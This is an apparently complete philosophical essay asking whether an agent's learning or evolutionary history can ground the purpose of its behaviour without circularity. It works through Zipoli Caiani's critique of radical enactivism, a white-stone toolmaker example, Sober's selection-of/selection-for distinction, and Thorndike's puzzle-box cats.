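# Can an agent's past explain the purpose of its present behaviour without circularity?

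## What it means for behaviour to have a purpose, and why philosophers look to its past

Purposive behaviour, also called goal-directed behaviour, aims at an outcome and can therefore succeed or fail. Someone who presses a light switch to light the room behaves purposively, but someone who accidentally pushes the switch while leaning against the wall does not, even though the light comes on in both cases. Most people would explain the difference between these two adults by saying that the first intended to turn on the light. It is less clear what to say about an infant reaching for a toy or a bacterium swimming towards sugar, yet biologists and psychologists routinely describe such behaviour as aiming at something. One answer is that a behaviour gets its goal from earlier behaviour and its results, in the life of the individual or its ancestors. Theories of this kind are called historical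 accounts of purpose, and critics have accused some of them of circularity.

Zipoli Caiani (2022) uses the light switch example in *Intelligence involves intensionality* to argue that intelligent behaviour has to be purposive. The leaning man lit the room by accident, so nobody would credit him with intelligence for it. Zipoli Caiani adds that people compare the intelligence of behaviours only when those behaviours share a goal. One way of opening a jar can be cleverer than another because both are ways of opening the jar. He distinguishes purpose from flexibility, the capacity to adjust to circumstances. A person pouring from a bottle, for example, takes account of how much liquid is in it and how much the glass will hold, and ignores the smell.

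If the bulb has blown, the person who pressed the switch to turn on the light has failed, but the man who leaned on it has not, because he wasn't trying to. So a theory of purpose has to supply a standard that a behaviour can fall short of, as well as describe what the behaviour brings about.

Students of animal behaviour often use the term "goal-directed" more narrowly. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that they use it, roughly, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. The broader sense suits this debate better because it leaves open whether there is any such representation, and much of the philosophers' disagreement is about that.

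### Why the goal cannot be the cause

We ordinarily explain a purposive act by citing its goal, as when we say that someone pressed a switch to get some light. Taken at face value, this explains an earlier event by a later one. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, illustrates the difficulty with the kidney, which must already be in the body before it can filter blood. How, then, can the filtering explain why the kidney is there? Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation.

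The difficulty is worse than one of timing, because the goal may never exist. Pruss (2015), in *Final causation*, points out that if something interferes and the outcome does not come about, the activity is no less explicable, although there is no outcome to explain it. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, describe the same oddity in mental life generally. A child can want to meet Santa Claus even though he does not exist, whereas kicking and other ordinary physical relations require both parties to exist.

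Whatever gives a behaviour its goal must therefore exist by the time the behaviour occurs, whether or not the goal is ever reached. A mental representation of the goal would meet both conditions. Garson gives the example of exercise, where a representation of future health, together with the runner's other beliefs and desires, causes the running, rather than future health itself. This explanation works well for runners but less well for creatures that may represent nothing, and it raises the question of what makes a brain state a representation of health. Representations can misrepresent, so they too have a standard they can fail to meet. Many philosophers explain that standard by saying that a representation has a function which it sometimes fails to perform. But as Garson notes, they cannot then use representation to explain function.

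Another candidate is the organism's present organisation. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reviews the theory that a system has a goal when its behaviour is plastic (it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes) and persistent (it compensates for disturbances). A hunting falcon meets both conditions, and so does a heat-seeking missile. On this theory, a system's history is irrelevant, so a machine assembled by accident could have a goal.

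Purpose is hard to define partly because behaviour can have a goal it never achieves. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when nothing comes out. The crouching fits waiting for a bird as well as it fits waiting for a mouse. One can reply that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues, however, that the most obvious ways of turning this reply into a definition either face counterexamples or become empty, and he explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems that cannot be reduced to anything simpler. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also look to present organisation, but they ground the norms that make error possible in an organism's maintenance of itself.

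Explaining a behaviour's purpose by its past seems more promising than explaining it by its future. The past is over before the behaviour begins, so the explanation needs no backward causation, and later events cannot change it. If cats crouch at mouseholes because crouching there has led to mice, then a cat crouching at one now is in a sense waiting for a mouse, even if no mouse comes.

### Wright's formula

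The best-known attempt to state such an idea precisely is that of the American philosopher Larry Wright, in 1976. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, attributes the same account to Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* of 1964. Let S be an agent, B a behaviour and G a goal. Then S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

(i) B tends to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

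The word "tends" in clause (i) allows for failure. Pressing switches generally turns on lights, and this remains true even when a particular bulb has blown. The clause rules out behaviour that has no disposition to produce the goal.

Clause (ii) excludes the leaning man. He satisfies clause (i), because pushing a switch with a shoulder tends to turn on the light just as reliably as pushing it with a finger. But he leaned because he was tired, not because pushing switches turns on lamps. Clause (ii) also separates a function from a side effect. Hearts pump blood and make a throbbing noise, but on the historical view only the pumping explains why there are hearts.

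Philosophers usually say that a tendency can bring something about through its earlier results. In Garson's schema, a thing of some type has a certain effect at one time; because of that effect, the thing persists or produces more of its type; and so there are things of that type at a later time. Wright calls this pattern "consequence-etiology", etiology being the study of causes. Natural selection is the plainest example. Learning can be another, when an act becomes more frequent because of what it led to before. The schema doesn't contain the word "goal" or "purpose", or any disguised equivalent, so it might be able to explain what purpose is.

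Nissen (1983) objects to Wright's account in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denying that intentional human action has a consequence-etiology. His objection seems strong. A guest tries an unfamiliar switch because she thinks it will turn on the light, and this belief would cause her to try it even if it were connected to nothing. A defender of Wright could say that the belief itself came from earlier switches, but that concedes that in her case the history works through a representation. Nissen also objects that the formula cannot handle some behaviour aimed at impossible goals. Someone who tries to trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass has a definite goal, but nothing she does tends to bring it about. A historical account can readily explain the purpose of the cat that fails tonight, but it has much more difficulty with a goal that nobody has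 ever reached.

Anyone who wants evolutionary history in particular to supply goals faces a further complication, because selection most directly fixes a behaviour's function, which can differ from its goal. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. According to Wright, experiments with artificial light show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while its function is to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks Wright has the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that a behaviour's function may be something that merely accompanies its goal.

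### Directedness without content

Radical enactivists rely on history more than anyone else. Enactivism is a family of views that treat the mind as something organisms do in dealing with their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* traces the term to *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, who already held that a history of interactions between organism and environment conditions all cognition. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed the radical version, and following it requires two technical notions.

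The content of a mental state is how it represents the world as being. Because it has content, a state can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. For example, the belief that there is coffee in the mug is false if the mug is empty.

The other is intensionality, spelled with an "s". (Intentionality, with a "t", is the philosophers' word for the mind being about or directed at something.) A description is intensional if its truth depends on how it presents a thing, and extensional if its truth depends only on which thing it is about. Zipoli Caiani uses the standard example of Jocasta, who was both the queen of Thebes and the mother of Oedipus. "Oedipus married the queen" remains true if "his mother" replaces "the queen", because both phrases refer to the woman he married. "Oedipus wanted to marry the queen" does not remain true after the same substitution, because he wanted to marry her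 as the queen and would have been horrified at the idea of marrying his mother.

Soutif and Márquez (2021) describe a dominant tendency in analytic philosophy to equate being about an object with having content. Radical enactivists reject this, holding that basic perception and action are directed at things in the world but have no content, which arrives only with language and other sophisticated social practices. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, similarly distinguishes a state's being directed at an object from its having content. Hutto, Myin and Satne call directedness without content ur-intentionality. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* notes that they took the concept from Muller's earlier discussion of Sachs. An animal with ur-intentionality has a target but does not represent it as being any particular way. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin accept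 that things may still look or feel a certain way to the animal, but deny that this amounts to representing them accurately or inaccurately.

Philosophers look to the past partly because of a demand that Jerry Fodor placed on any scientific account of the mind's directedness. As Schlicht and Starzak report, he wanted the account to use terms that are not themselves intentional, semantic or teleological, and that do not otherwise beg the question. The leading candidate is teleosemantics, which derives the content of a representation from biological function. Millikan, who did much to develop it, holds in *Explanation in Biopsychology* that evolutionary history determines function and current dispositions do not. Hutto and Myin agree that teleosemantics is the best theory of its kind, but they think it does not explain content. A history of selection can explain how an organism is supposed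 to respond to its environment, and when its response has gone wrong, but going wrong in this sense is not the same as being false. A diseased kidney, for example, does its job badly without being mistaken about anything. They therefore propose a modified version, teleosemiotics, in which a history of selection fixes what an organism targets but does not supply any content.

Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist, raised the case of birdsong in reply to Hutto and Myin's summary of their book. A young bird listens to an adult's song and may then go for months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly, and it gradually improves by comparing what it hears itself sing with what it heard before. If it goes deaf, it never gets the song right. Thomson asked how anyone could explain this without a stored representation of the song. Myin answered that the adult's singing had changed the young bird's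 brain, that this change shaped the later learning, and that a correspondence between song and brain was all the explanation required. Thomson was not persuaded, and it is hard to see what the bird corrects its errors against if nothing in it counts as a standard. But he also granted that correspondence alone is not representation, since a tree's shadow corresponds to the time of day, and that "some kind of teleology" is also necessary. Both men therefore have to explain where purpose comes from.

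Someone who believes in mental content can say that the bird's goal is whatever its present state represents as the thing to achieve. Radical enactivists explain the bird's behaviour without content, so all they can point to in the present is a nervous system wired to respond in certain ways. Those responses have many effects, and nothing in the wiring determines which effect is the target and which are by-products. The bird's history has to determine the target and set the standard by which a response fails, and it has to do both without presupposing content. Hutto and Myin accept this requirement. In a passage from their book that Zipoli Caiani quotes, they say that the history of an organism's attunement to its environment is what can "normatively fix what is intentionally targeted by the behavior".

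Zipoli Caiani replies that this is circular. If past behaviours can give a present behaviour its goal only because they already had that goal, the account explains purpose in terms of purpose and leaves open how the earlier behaviours got their goal.

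## A toolmaker among white stones and the charge of circularity

Levallois is a prehistoric technique for making stone tools. The toolmaker trims a lump of stone into a suitable shape and then strikes off a sharp flake of fairly predictable form. This takes more skill than the older method of standing a stone on an anvil and hitting it with another stone. It also seems to take planning, because the toolmaker has to find the right kind of stone, prepare it with a particular flake in mind and allow for the peculiarities of each piece.

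In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin discuss this kind of toolmaking by people who had no language. Hutto and Myin think these toolmakers had no mental content either, so nothing in the toolmaker's mind can describe the flake she wants to make, but they still think she behaves purposively. Zipoli Caiani reports their view that decisions and intentions of this basic kind "emerge through interacting and engaging with the material over time".

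On his reading, roughly, a toolmaker handles many stones, and certain movements regularly go together with certain features of the stones. She becomes attuned to those features, meaning that she comes to respond to them in characteristic ways. Her responses now tend towards particular outcomes, such as a detached flake, and this tendency is what it is for her to have a goal. The same history explains her flexibility, since she has learned to move differently when the stones differ. According to Facchin's *Is radically enactive imagination really contentless?*, Hutto and Myin also speculate that sensory images guided the toolmakers' hands, and they think that these images had no content either. An image of a flake could help someone to make one without being an accurate or inaccurate picture of anything.

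Zipoli Caiani complains that radical enactivists have never said precisely what attunement is or when an organism counts as attuned. He finds this awkward because they don't let others use content in explanations without defining it properly. The complaint is fair, but his main objections are more fundamental. He thinks that the toolmaker's history cannot determine what her goal is, and that appealing to it presupposes that she already had goals.

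### One pile of stones, two goals

Zipoli Caiani finds no explicit definition of a goal in the radical enactivists' work, so he constructs one for them. Because their notion of a goal cannot depend on how the agent represents it, he infers that a goal must be an extensional arrangement of the agent and her surroundings towards which her behaviour tends over time, such as one that matters for her survival. Two behaviours that tend towards the same arrangement therefore have the same goal.

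He then imagines a toolmaker who lives where all the stones suitable for Levallois work ("usable" stones) are white, and all the white stones are usable. Whenever she is holding a usable stone she is holding a white stone, and both descriptions apply to the same arrangement of hand and stone. On the definition above, collecting usable stones and collecting white stones are therefore the same goal. Yet they seem different. If her neighbour gathers white stones to decorate a grave, the two women may come home with identical piles, but most of us would say they were trying to do different things.

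Zipoli Caiani gives two reasons for thinking that the goals differ. First, if usable stones of another colour turned up, holding a usable stone would no longer be the same thing as holding a white one. Second, the toolmaker and her neighbour succeed for different reasons, even when they pick up the same stone. She succeeds because the stone is usable, regardless of its colour, while her neighbour succeeds because it is white.

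He concludes that a behaviour can have one of these goals rather than the other only under a mode of presentation, a way the agent takes the thing she is after. The toolmaker must intend the stone *as* usable. Modes of presentation belong to content, so we cannot explain her purpose without attributing content to her. Zipoli Caiani (2021), in *Intelligenza e Ur-Intenzionalità*, had already drawn this conclusion from the purposiveness and flexibility of intelligent behaviour.

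A radical enactivist might try to avoid the circularity by saying that natural laws guide the toolmaker's behaviour, and that these laws hold however anyone describes the stones. Zipoli Caiani replies that there are no known laws of stone collecting, and that even if there were, two behaviours could obey them and produce the same arrangement but have different goals. This seems right, since we couldn't work out which woman is making tools from a law that leads both of them to the same pile of stones.

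His two reasons show that a goal is more than a final arrangement of hand and stone. But the claim that only a mode of presentation could make the difference goes further. Suppose the usable stones are usable because they are fine-grained, and the fine-grained stones are the same stones as the white ones. When the toolmaker strikes one, it flakes because it is fine-grained, not because it is white. So two properties can coincide in every available case and still differ in what they explain, without any mode of presentation and without depending on anyone's mind. The radical enactivist needs to show that the toolmaker's history contains a difference of this kind.

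Zipoli Caiani's own conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. He claims only that we can't explain intelligent behaviour without attributing content, and does not claim that there are representations in the toolmaker's head. He compares his position to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of explaining what something does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. If someone insists that we cannot attribute modes of presentation to animals, he is prepared to say that animal behaviour is not intelligent.

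### Explaining purpose by purpose

The radical enactivist he imagines replies by appealing to history. On this view, the toolmaker's collecting is purposive because her past dealings with stones caused it, and how she takes the stones makes no difference. In her part of the world, the usable stones have always been the white ones, so she has never needed to present them specifically as usable ones or as white ones.

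This is the reply that Zipoli Caiani calls circular. He takes it to mean that the toolmaker's earlier collecting was already directed at the goal, and that her present collecting has the goal because the earlier collecting caused it. That account, which we can call the prior-purpose version, amounts to this rule:

A behaviour has goal G if and only if an earlier behaviour that had goal G caused it.

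The rule is recursive, meaning that to apply it to one case, we must already have applied it to another. Recursive rules are often sound. For example, someone is a descendant of Genghis Khan if and only if she is a child of Genghis Khan or a child of one of his descendants. This definition uses the word "descendant", but it works because it has a base case, the children of Genghis Khan, whom we can identify without knowing what a descendant is. The rule about goals, however, has no base case.

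Suppose the toolmaker's lineage has collected stones a thousand times, each occasion causing the next. Nothing came before the first occasion, so no earlier behaviour with a goal caused it, and by the rule it had no goal. Only the first occasion came before the second, so the second had no goal either. The same reasoning applies to every later occasion. A world in which nobody has ever aimed at anything fits the rule, and if the past is finite, no other kind of world does.

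An infinite past would not help much. Each act of collecting would have the goal if and only if the previous one did, so either all of them would have it or none would. The rule would not settle which, or what the goal was. It would allow that everyone in the series had been after usable stones, white stones, both, or something else entirely.

Zipoli Caiani mostly states the account with "if" rather than "if and only if". On this more modest version, when a behaviour with a goal causes another in the right way, the second has that goal too. This might well be true, and it doesn't imply that nothing has a goal. But it only explains how a behaviour gets its goal from an earlier one, so somebody who accepted it would still need a different explanation of how any behaviour came to have a goal in the first place.

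Whether this explanation is circular depends on the question. If someone asks what it is for a behaviour to have a goal, it is circular to answer that a behaviour with that goal caused it, because one has to know what having a goal is to understand the answer. But if someone asks why the toolmaker is collecting stones today when she could be picking berries, it is not circular to answer that she was collecting stones yesterday and found a good place for them, since the two trips are different events. We can also ask why she went yesterday, and if every answer cites an earlier trip, the explanation is an infinite regress rather than a circle.

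Chains of this kind can also be harmless. In a candlelit procession, each person lights her candle from the one in front. The burning candle ahead explains why this one is burning, and the explanation isn't circular because we can say what burning is without mentioning other candles. "To burn is to have been lit by something burning" doesn't explain what combustion is, but it is a reasonable description of how fire spreads. Likewise, past purposes can explain present ones as long as something else explains what a purpose is. The prior-purpose version includes no such explanation, so Zipoli Caiani is right to reject it.

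### Does there have to be a first purpose?

It may seem that the historical account now needs a first purposive act, performed by some ancestor whose own parents had only ever banged stones about aimlessly. That is hard to believe in. There is a well-known puzzle about ancestry with the same structure, which the philosopher David Sanford published in 1975 and Dennett later made popular. It goes:

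1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. There have been only finitely many mammals.
3. If there has ever been a mammal, then by (1) its mother was a mammal, and so was her mother, and so on without end, which contradicts (2).
4. So there have never been any mammals.

Since there are mammals, we must reject one of the premises, and the only plausible candidate is (1). But rejecting it seems to commit us to a Prime Mammal, a mammal whose mother was not one. Dennett thinks we should reject (1) without looking for the Prime Mammal. Mammals descend from animals that were clearly not mammals through a very long series of intermediate creatures, and there is no reason to expect that any particular birth produced the first mammal.

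The same could be true of purpose. There may have been no first purposive act of stone collecting, only a long series of acts, each a little more purposive than the one before. So it would be unfair to demand that radical enactivists name the first. Dennett used the puzzle to make a similar point about free will, that a person can be responsible without ever having performed a special act that made her responsible.

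This doesn't save the prior-purpose version. The series leading to mammals can be gradual because hair, milk and the bones of the jaw and ear can all change gradually, and we can describe those changes without using the word "mammal". The prior-purpose version identifies no comparable changes. Suppose that purposiveness comes in degrees from 0 to 1 and that each behaviour inherits its degree from the behaviour that caused it. If the earliest banging of stones had degree 0, the thousandth behaviour in the series also has degree 0. To get from 0 to 1 in a thousand steps, purposiveness would have to increase by an average of 0.001 a step, and inheritance can't produce that increase. So a historical account doesn't need a sharp beginning, but it still has to explain what makes behaviour more purposive without appealing to purpose.

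### The way out through functions

Zipoli Caiani considers one way radical enactivists could supply what is missing. They could say that goals are proper functions, Millikan's term for the effects for which selection has favoured a trait. As he presents the idea, a behaviour has a goal if selection favoured it for an effect that contributes to the organism's inclusive fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. He grants that this is not circular, since the goal no longer depends on earlier behaviours having had the same goal. At one point he says that what matters is whether *having that goal* contributes to fitness, which would make the account circular again. He should say *having that effect*, because an earlier act can have an effect without aiming at it.

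Hutto and Myin appear to hold a view of this sort already. Facchin reports that they find Millikan's proper functions too restrictive and use a broader notion. As he understands it, an item's function is whatever it robustly produces as a result of a process that selected such items for what they produced. Such processes include natural selection and both individual and social learning. Counting learning matters for the toolmaker, because natural selection probably never favoured collecting Levallois stones as such, and she would have learned to do it.

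No radical enactivist seems to have published a reply to the circularity charge of 2022, so the reply given here is a reconstruction based on this notion of function. A radical enactivist could reply that Zipoli Caiani has attacked the wrong account. The toolmaker's early handling of stones need not have been aimed at finding usable ones. It only had to lead to usable ones some of the time, and to become more frequent because it did. In this prior-effect version of the historical account, the base case is an act with a useful result but no goal. Hutto and Myin say that a history of attunement fixes what behaviour targets, which does not require the attuning episodes to have been purposive. Zipoli Caiani adds that requirement when he restates their view as an appeal to a "history of purposive interactions".

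Zipoli Caiani also objects that it is highly controversial whether biological traits have functions independently of what biologists do. He cites several philosophers in support, though their claims differ. Huneman says that scientists have to choose methods and adopt hypotheses before they can establish a trait's function. Germain and colleagues argue that some legitimate explanations by function, for example in biomedical research, do not rely on natural selection. Cash goes furthest, and says that there is "no such thing as the function of a biological mechanism, simpliciter", apart from human judgments and interests. Zipoli Caiani argues that if ascribing functions takes such sophisticated human practices, then radical enactivists cannot use functions to explain purpose in creatures that lack them.

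The obvious reply is that ascribing a function to something is different from its having one. Dating a rock takes a laboratory and a good deal of theory, but the rock's age doesn't depend on either. Huneman's point, as Zipoli Caiani reports it, is about how scientists discover functions, which is compatible with the functions having existed all along. Germain and colleagues show that "function" has more than one legitimate meaning, but once we have chosen a meaning, our interests need not affect whether something has a function in that sense. For example, whether a habit of collecting stones persisted because it produced flakes depends only on what happened long ago.

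Only Cash's claim would give Zipoli Caiani what he needs, but he does not commit himself to it. In a footnote, he says it is controversial whether his analysis leads to the view that there are no functions in nature or to the more cautious view that functional explanations help scientists discover real patterns. On the cautious view, the patterns existed before the scientists did, so a radical enactivist can appeal to them.

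Another problem is whose content is involved. Zipoli Caiani explains that ascribing functions implies attributing content to the community of agents who ascribe them. Radical enactivists readily agree that biologists have contentful thoughts. But this doesn't show that the toolmaker has any, just as geologists' need for concepts to explain volcanoes doesn't show that volcanoes have concepts.

He could answer that he is concerned with explanation throughout, and that on his view people also attribute content to the toolmaker for explanatory purposes. But then the objection counts equally against his own proposal. If functions are unavailable because ascribing them takes a sophisticated culture, then so are modes of presentation, since he accepts the radical enactivists' claim that ascribing content does too. In *On Ur-intentionality*, Soutif and Márquez favour a position close to his, on which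 we ascribe content to basic minds without taking a stand on the metaphysics. They argue that explanations of basic cognition lose something important when content is removed from teleosemantics. That loss would be a better reason for preferring content to function than the fact that humans do the ascribing.

### Changing the colours

A history of effects has to pick out the right goal as well as avoid circularity. In the toolmaker's surroundings, every successful act of collecting produced a stone that was both usable and white. It is not obvious how that history could favour one description of the goal over the other.

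Suppose that only the fine-grained stones are usable, and that there are a hundred stones in the valley where the toolmaker learned her trade. She then moves to a second valley, also with a hundred stones, where colour and grain are unrelated.

| Kind of stone | First valley | Second valley | Flakes properly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, fine-grained | 60 | 25 | Yes |
| White, coarse | 0 | 25 | No |
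| Dark, fine-grained | 0 | 25 | Yes |
| Dark, coarse | 40 | 25 | No |

In the first valley, all 60 white stones flake and none of the 40 dark ones do, so nobody could tell by counting whether colour or grain was responsible. In the second valley it is easy to tell, because there are white and dark stones of each grain. All 50 fine-grained stones flake and none of the 50 coarse ones do, so once we know a stone's grain, its colour makes no difference to whether it flakes.

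This was just as true in the first valley, although nothing there revealed it. If someone had stained a fine-grained white stone with soot, it would still have flaked. So there was already a fact about which property caused the toolmaker's past success, and it did not depend on how anyone thought about the stones. If she kept collecting because collecting led to flakes, then getting fine-grained stones kept her collecting, and their whiteness merely accompanied the fine grain.

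How she recognises a good stone is a separate question. Suppose she goes by colour. In the second valley she will pick up the 50 white stones, and 25 of them will be useless. All 50 would be successes if her goal were to collect white stones, but 25 are mistakes when judged by what sustained her collecting in the past. Now suppose she goes by grain, perhaps by feeling the surface. She will pick up the 50 fine-grained stones and make no mistakes. Her behaviour in the second valley differs between the two cases, but her history gives her the same goal in both. The move reveals her cue, the property she uses to find what she is after.

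In his discussion of flexibility, Zipoli Caiani also changes the colours, but for a different purpose. He supposes that the toolmaker keeps collecting usable stones when they are no longer white, and asks what could explain this unless she had thought of them as usable all along. But her cue could explain it, since she would carry on as before if she had always gone by the feel of the surface.

A radical enactivist might apply this suggestion to vision and say that the toolmaker responds to the features of the light that indicate a stone's shape, and not to those that indicate its colour. Zipoli Caiani replies that the two never occur separately in her environment, so her sensitivity to such patterns does not settle which property she is attending to. That is true if our only evidence is a record of which stones she picked up, but there is more to her sensitivity than that record. Suppose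 a vending machine identifies coins by their diameter. Every genuine coin of the right diameter also has the right weight, so a list of accepted coins won't show which property the machine uses. But we can find out that it uses diameter by opening it up or inserting a washer of the right size. The machine does not need to represent the coin as having a certain diameter to do this.

### Selection of white stones, selection for usable ones

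The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced two useful terms for this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). "Selection of" describes which things come out of a process, and "selection for" describes the property that caused them to. His illustration is a child's toy containing balls of several sizes, with a different colour for each size, and layers with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because their size got them through the holes.

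This means that the toolmaker's learning involved selection of collecting white stones and selection for collecting usable ones. The toolmaker sorts stones, while her learning sorts her ways of behaving, keeping some and dropping others. If she goes by colour, she selects stones for their whiteness, because their whiteness causes her to pick them up. Her learning, however, involves selection for getting usable stones. The historical account takes her goal from her learning and her cue from how she sorts stones, and it would get the goal wrong if it confused the two processes.

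Goode and Griffiths warned in 1995 that philosophers misuse Sober's distinction. Hutto and Myin explain that the warning arose from a debate about what a frog represents when it snaps at a fly. Philosophers argued about whether the correct description was "small, dark and moving", "nutritious", "fly" or something else. Goode and Griffiths thought the descriptions were complementary, so there was no need to choose. If we insisted on assigning a content, it would be a list that included all of them.

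Their warning applies to the stones in two ways. First, several descriptions of the toolmaker's goal pass Sober's test. Her collecting persisted because it got her fine-grained stones, but also because it got her stones that flake, and sharp edges, and, say, meat. These are successive links in one causal chain, so it would be a mistake to pick one and dismiss the others as side effects. The history therefore rules out some descriptions of her goal but leaves more than one.

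The warning also makes trouble for the claim that whiteness was incidental. The list for the frog includes "small, dark and moving", which describes the frog's cue, so if the toolmaker goes by colour, it seems that her list should include "white". Whiteness never helped a stone to flake, but responding to it helped her find stones that flaked, because in the first valley the white ones were the ones that did. Colour was as irrelevant as the green of Sober's balls only if she went by grain.

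This matters when she picks up one of the 25 coarse white stones in the second valley. It satisfies one description on her list and fails another, so we can't tell from the list alone whether she has succeeded. We also need to know how the descriptions are related. Collecting white stones was useful only when it brought in stones that flaked, and would have died out otherwise, whereas collecting stones that flaked would have been useful whatever their colour. So picking up white stones was a means of getting stones that flaked. When she picks up the coarse white stone, she carries out the means but doesn't achieve the end. This extends Goode and Griffiths' point beyond anything Hutto and Myin say about it, but is compatible with their claim that the descriptions do not compete.

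### Myin's reply to the earlier paper

Radical enactivists have not answered the 2022 paper, but it continues an argument that Myin had already joined. In earlier work, Zipoli Caiani argued that recognising what an object is affects how an agent perceives affordances, the possibilities for action that her surroundings offer. If recognising something as a cup changes how she is ready to grasp it, then even simple visual guidance of action seems to involve presenting things in a certain way.

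Myin answered in *On the importance of correctly locating content* (2020) that radical enactivism can accommodate this evidence if we understand how it relates basic cognition to cognition with content. Radical enactivists never denied that perceiving affordances can involve content, once the perceiver belongs to a culture with the right practices. As Zipoli Caiani summarises the reply, showing that many such behaviours have a contentful explanation does not show that all of them need one. To refute radical enactivism, Zipoli Caiani would have to show that no intelligent behaviour can be explained without content. Myin had in mind the behaviour of animals, and of hominids from before the relevant practices existed.

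This is a good reply to evidence about people who already have language. It does not answer the argument about the white stones, which Zipoli Caiani devised to meet Myin's demand and which is supposed to apply to every purposive behaviour. Zipoli Caiani also responds to Myin's proposal that a sensory image could lead the toolmaker to "select those stones most similar to previously encountered stones" without being accurate or inaccurate. Which stones are most similar depends on the respect in which they are compared. A usable black stone resembles the old white ones in what one can do with it, while a useless white stone resembles them in colour. Zipoli Caiani concludes that the image can explain why she picks the black stone only if it presents the old stones as usable.

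The word "similar" does not answer this question. A radical enactivist could answer, as the vending machine case suggests, that the stones are similar in whatever respect the toolmaker's responses are sensitive to. This is again a reconstruction, and it means giving up the idea that the image alone explains her choice. The image explains it only together with her acquired sensitivity to grain or shape.

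The images cause another difficulty, because Facchin argues that they have content by the radical enactivists' own standards. He borrows five conditions for a vehicle of content: it must carry information about something, have the function of tracking that thing or helping to track it, be able to misrepresent it, belong to a wider system of representations, and be usable when the thing is absent. He argues that basic sensory images meet all five. His argument depends on reading Hutto and Myin's images as the brain's predictions of its own sensory input, though he admits they do not explicitly say this. If he is right, a toolmaker who worked from images would not be an example of purpose without content, and radical enactivists would do better to explain her skill without images.

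### Whether the targets can stay extensional

Myin and Hutto have described ur-intentionality as "intentionality without intensionality", but it is not clear that they can keep this description if they use Sober's distinction. On the historical account, the sentence "Her collecting targets usable stones" is true of the toolmaker in the first valley. If she goes by grain, replacing "usable" with "white" makes the sentence false on the same account, even though both words apply to exactly the same stones. The sentence is therefore intensional by the test that the case of Jocasta illustrated.

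The natural response is that a sentence about the toolmaker can be intensional without her having a mode of presentation. "The stone flaked because it was fine-grained" is intensional by the same test, since it becomes false when "white" replaces "fine-grained", yet it doesn't imply that anything has a mode of presentation. Sentences about causes are often intensional because their truth depends on which property did the causing. The sentence about the toolmaker's target is intensional for the same reason, since its truth depends on which property caused her past success. Radical enactivists can therefore accept that descriptions of targets are intensional and still deny that the toolmaker has any state that could be true or false. They can't accept Zipoli Caiani's definition of a goal as an arrangement of agent and environment, because it makes the two goals the same, but he constructed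 that definition for them and they don't need it.

Hutto and Myin allow that the stones look and feel a certain way to her, but that would not distinguish the two goals. A usable stone in the first valley both looks white and feels smooth, so the history has to distinguish them.

Zipoli Caiani could say that radical enactivists would be conceding nearly everything, since he claimed only that explanations of purpose have to be intensional, not that the toolmaker has representations in her head. But they would still disagree about where the difference between the two goals comes from. He locates it in how the toolmaker takes the stones, while the historical account locates it in what made her collecting worthwhile. On his view, she could want stones that flake without wanting meat, or want meat and regard the stones as a nuisance. Her history cannot distinguish these cases, because flakes and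 meat both helped to keep her collecting.

Views that accept representation can run into the same limit. In the discussion of Hutto and Myin's summary, Thomson granted that the neuroscientist's notion of representation, which he was defending against them, also fails to separate contents that apply to exactly the same things. He was open to the idea that finer distinctions might need language and social practices, which is close to what radical enactivists believe. If a toolmaker without language had no purposes finer than those her history can distinguish, the limit is no problem for radical enactivists. Anyone who thinks she could have wanted the flake for its own sake will need more than her history to explain that purpose.

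## A cat in a puzzle box and learning from effects

The prior-effect version of the historical account requires cases in which behaviour becomes more frequent because of an outcome it was not originally aimed at. We can only suppose this happened to the toolmaker, since nobody watched her learn. But in the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched and timed cats as they learned to escape from boxes. He published the results as a monograph in 1898 and reprinted them in *Animal Intelligence* (1911).

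Thorndike thought earlier writers had relied too much on anecdotes. Dogs get lost hundreds of times without anyone reporting it, he remarked, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a famous story. Usually, no one knew what such an animal had done before, either. Thorndike wanted to see the whole process of learning, including the failures.

### Thorndike's boxes

Most of the boxes were about 20 inches long and 12 inches high. Each had a door that opened when the cat did something simple, such as pulling a loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. Thorndike put a hungry cat inside, left food in sight outside, and timed the cat's escape. If the cat had not escaped after ten or fifteen minutes, he usually took it out without feeding it. He repeated this until the cat escaped quickly every time.

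Most of the cats struggled violently at first. They tried to squeeze through gaps, bit the bars and clawed at anything they could reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a break. They paid little attention to the food. Eventually, a cat clawing all over the box would catch the loop or button and the door would open.

Cat 12, which was about five months old, had 24 trials in box A, where a wire loop hung near the front. It could open the door by clawing the loop, biting it or even rubbing against it in the right way. The cat took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds to escape on its first six trials, and 5, 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds on its last six. Its average time fell from about 64 seconds to 7 seconds.

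The cat took three times as long to escape on the third trial as on the second, which would be surprising if it had understood the loop after its first escape. Thorndike's explanation was that the first few successes may all be accidents, which can happen early or late. He thought the pleasure of escaping gradually "stamped in" the successful movement, while the unsuccessful ones died out.

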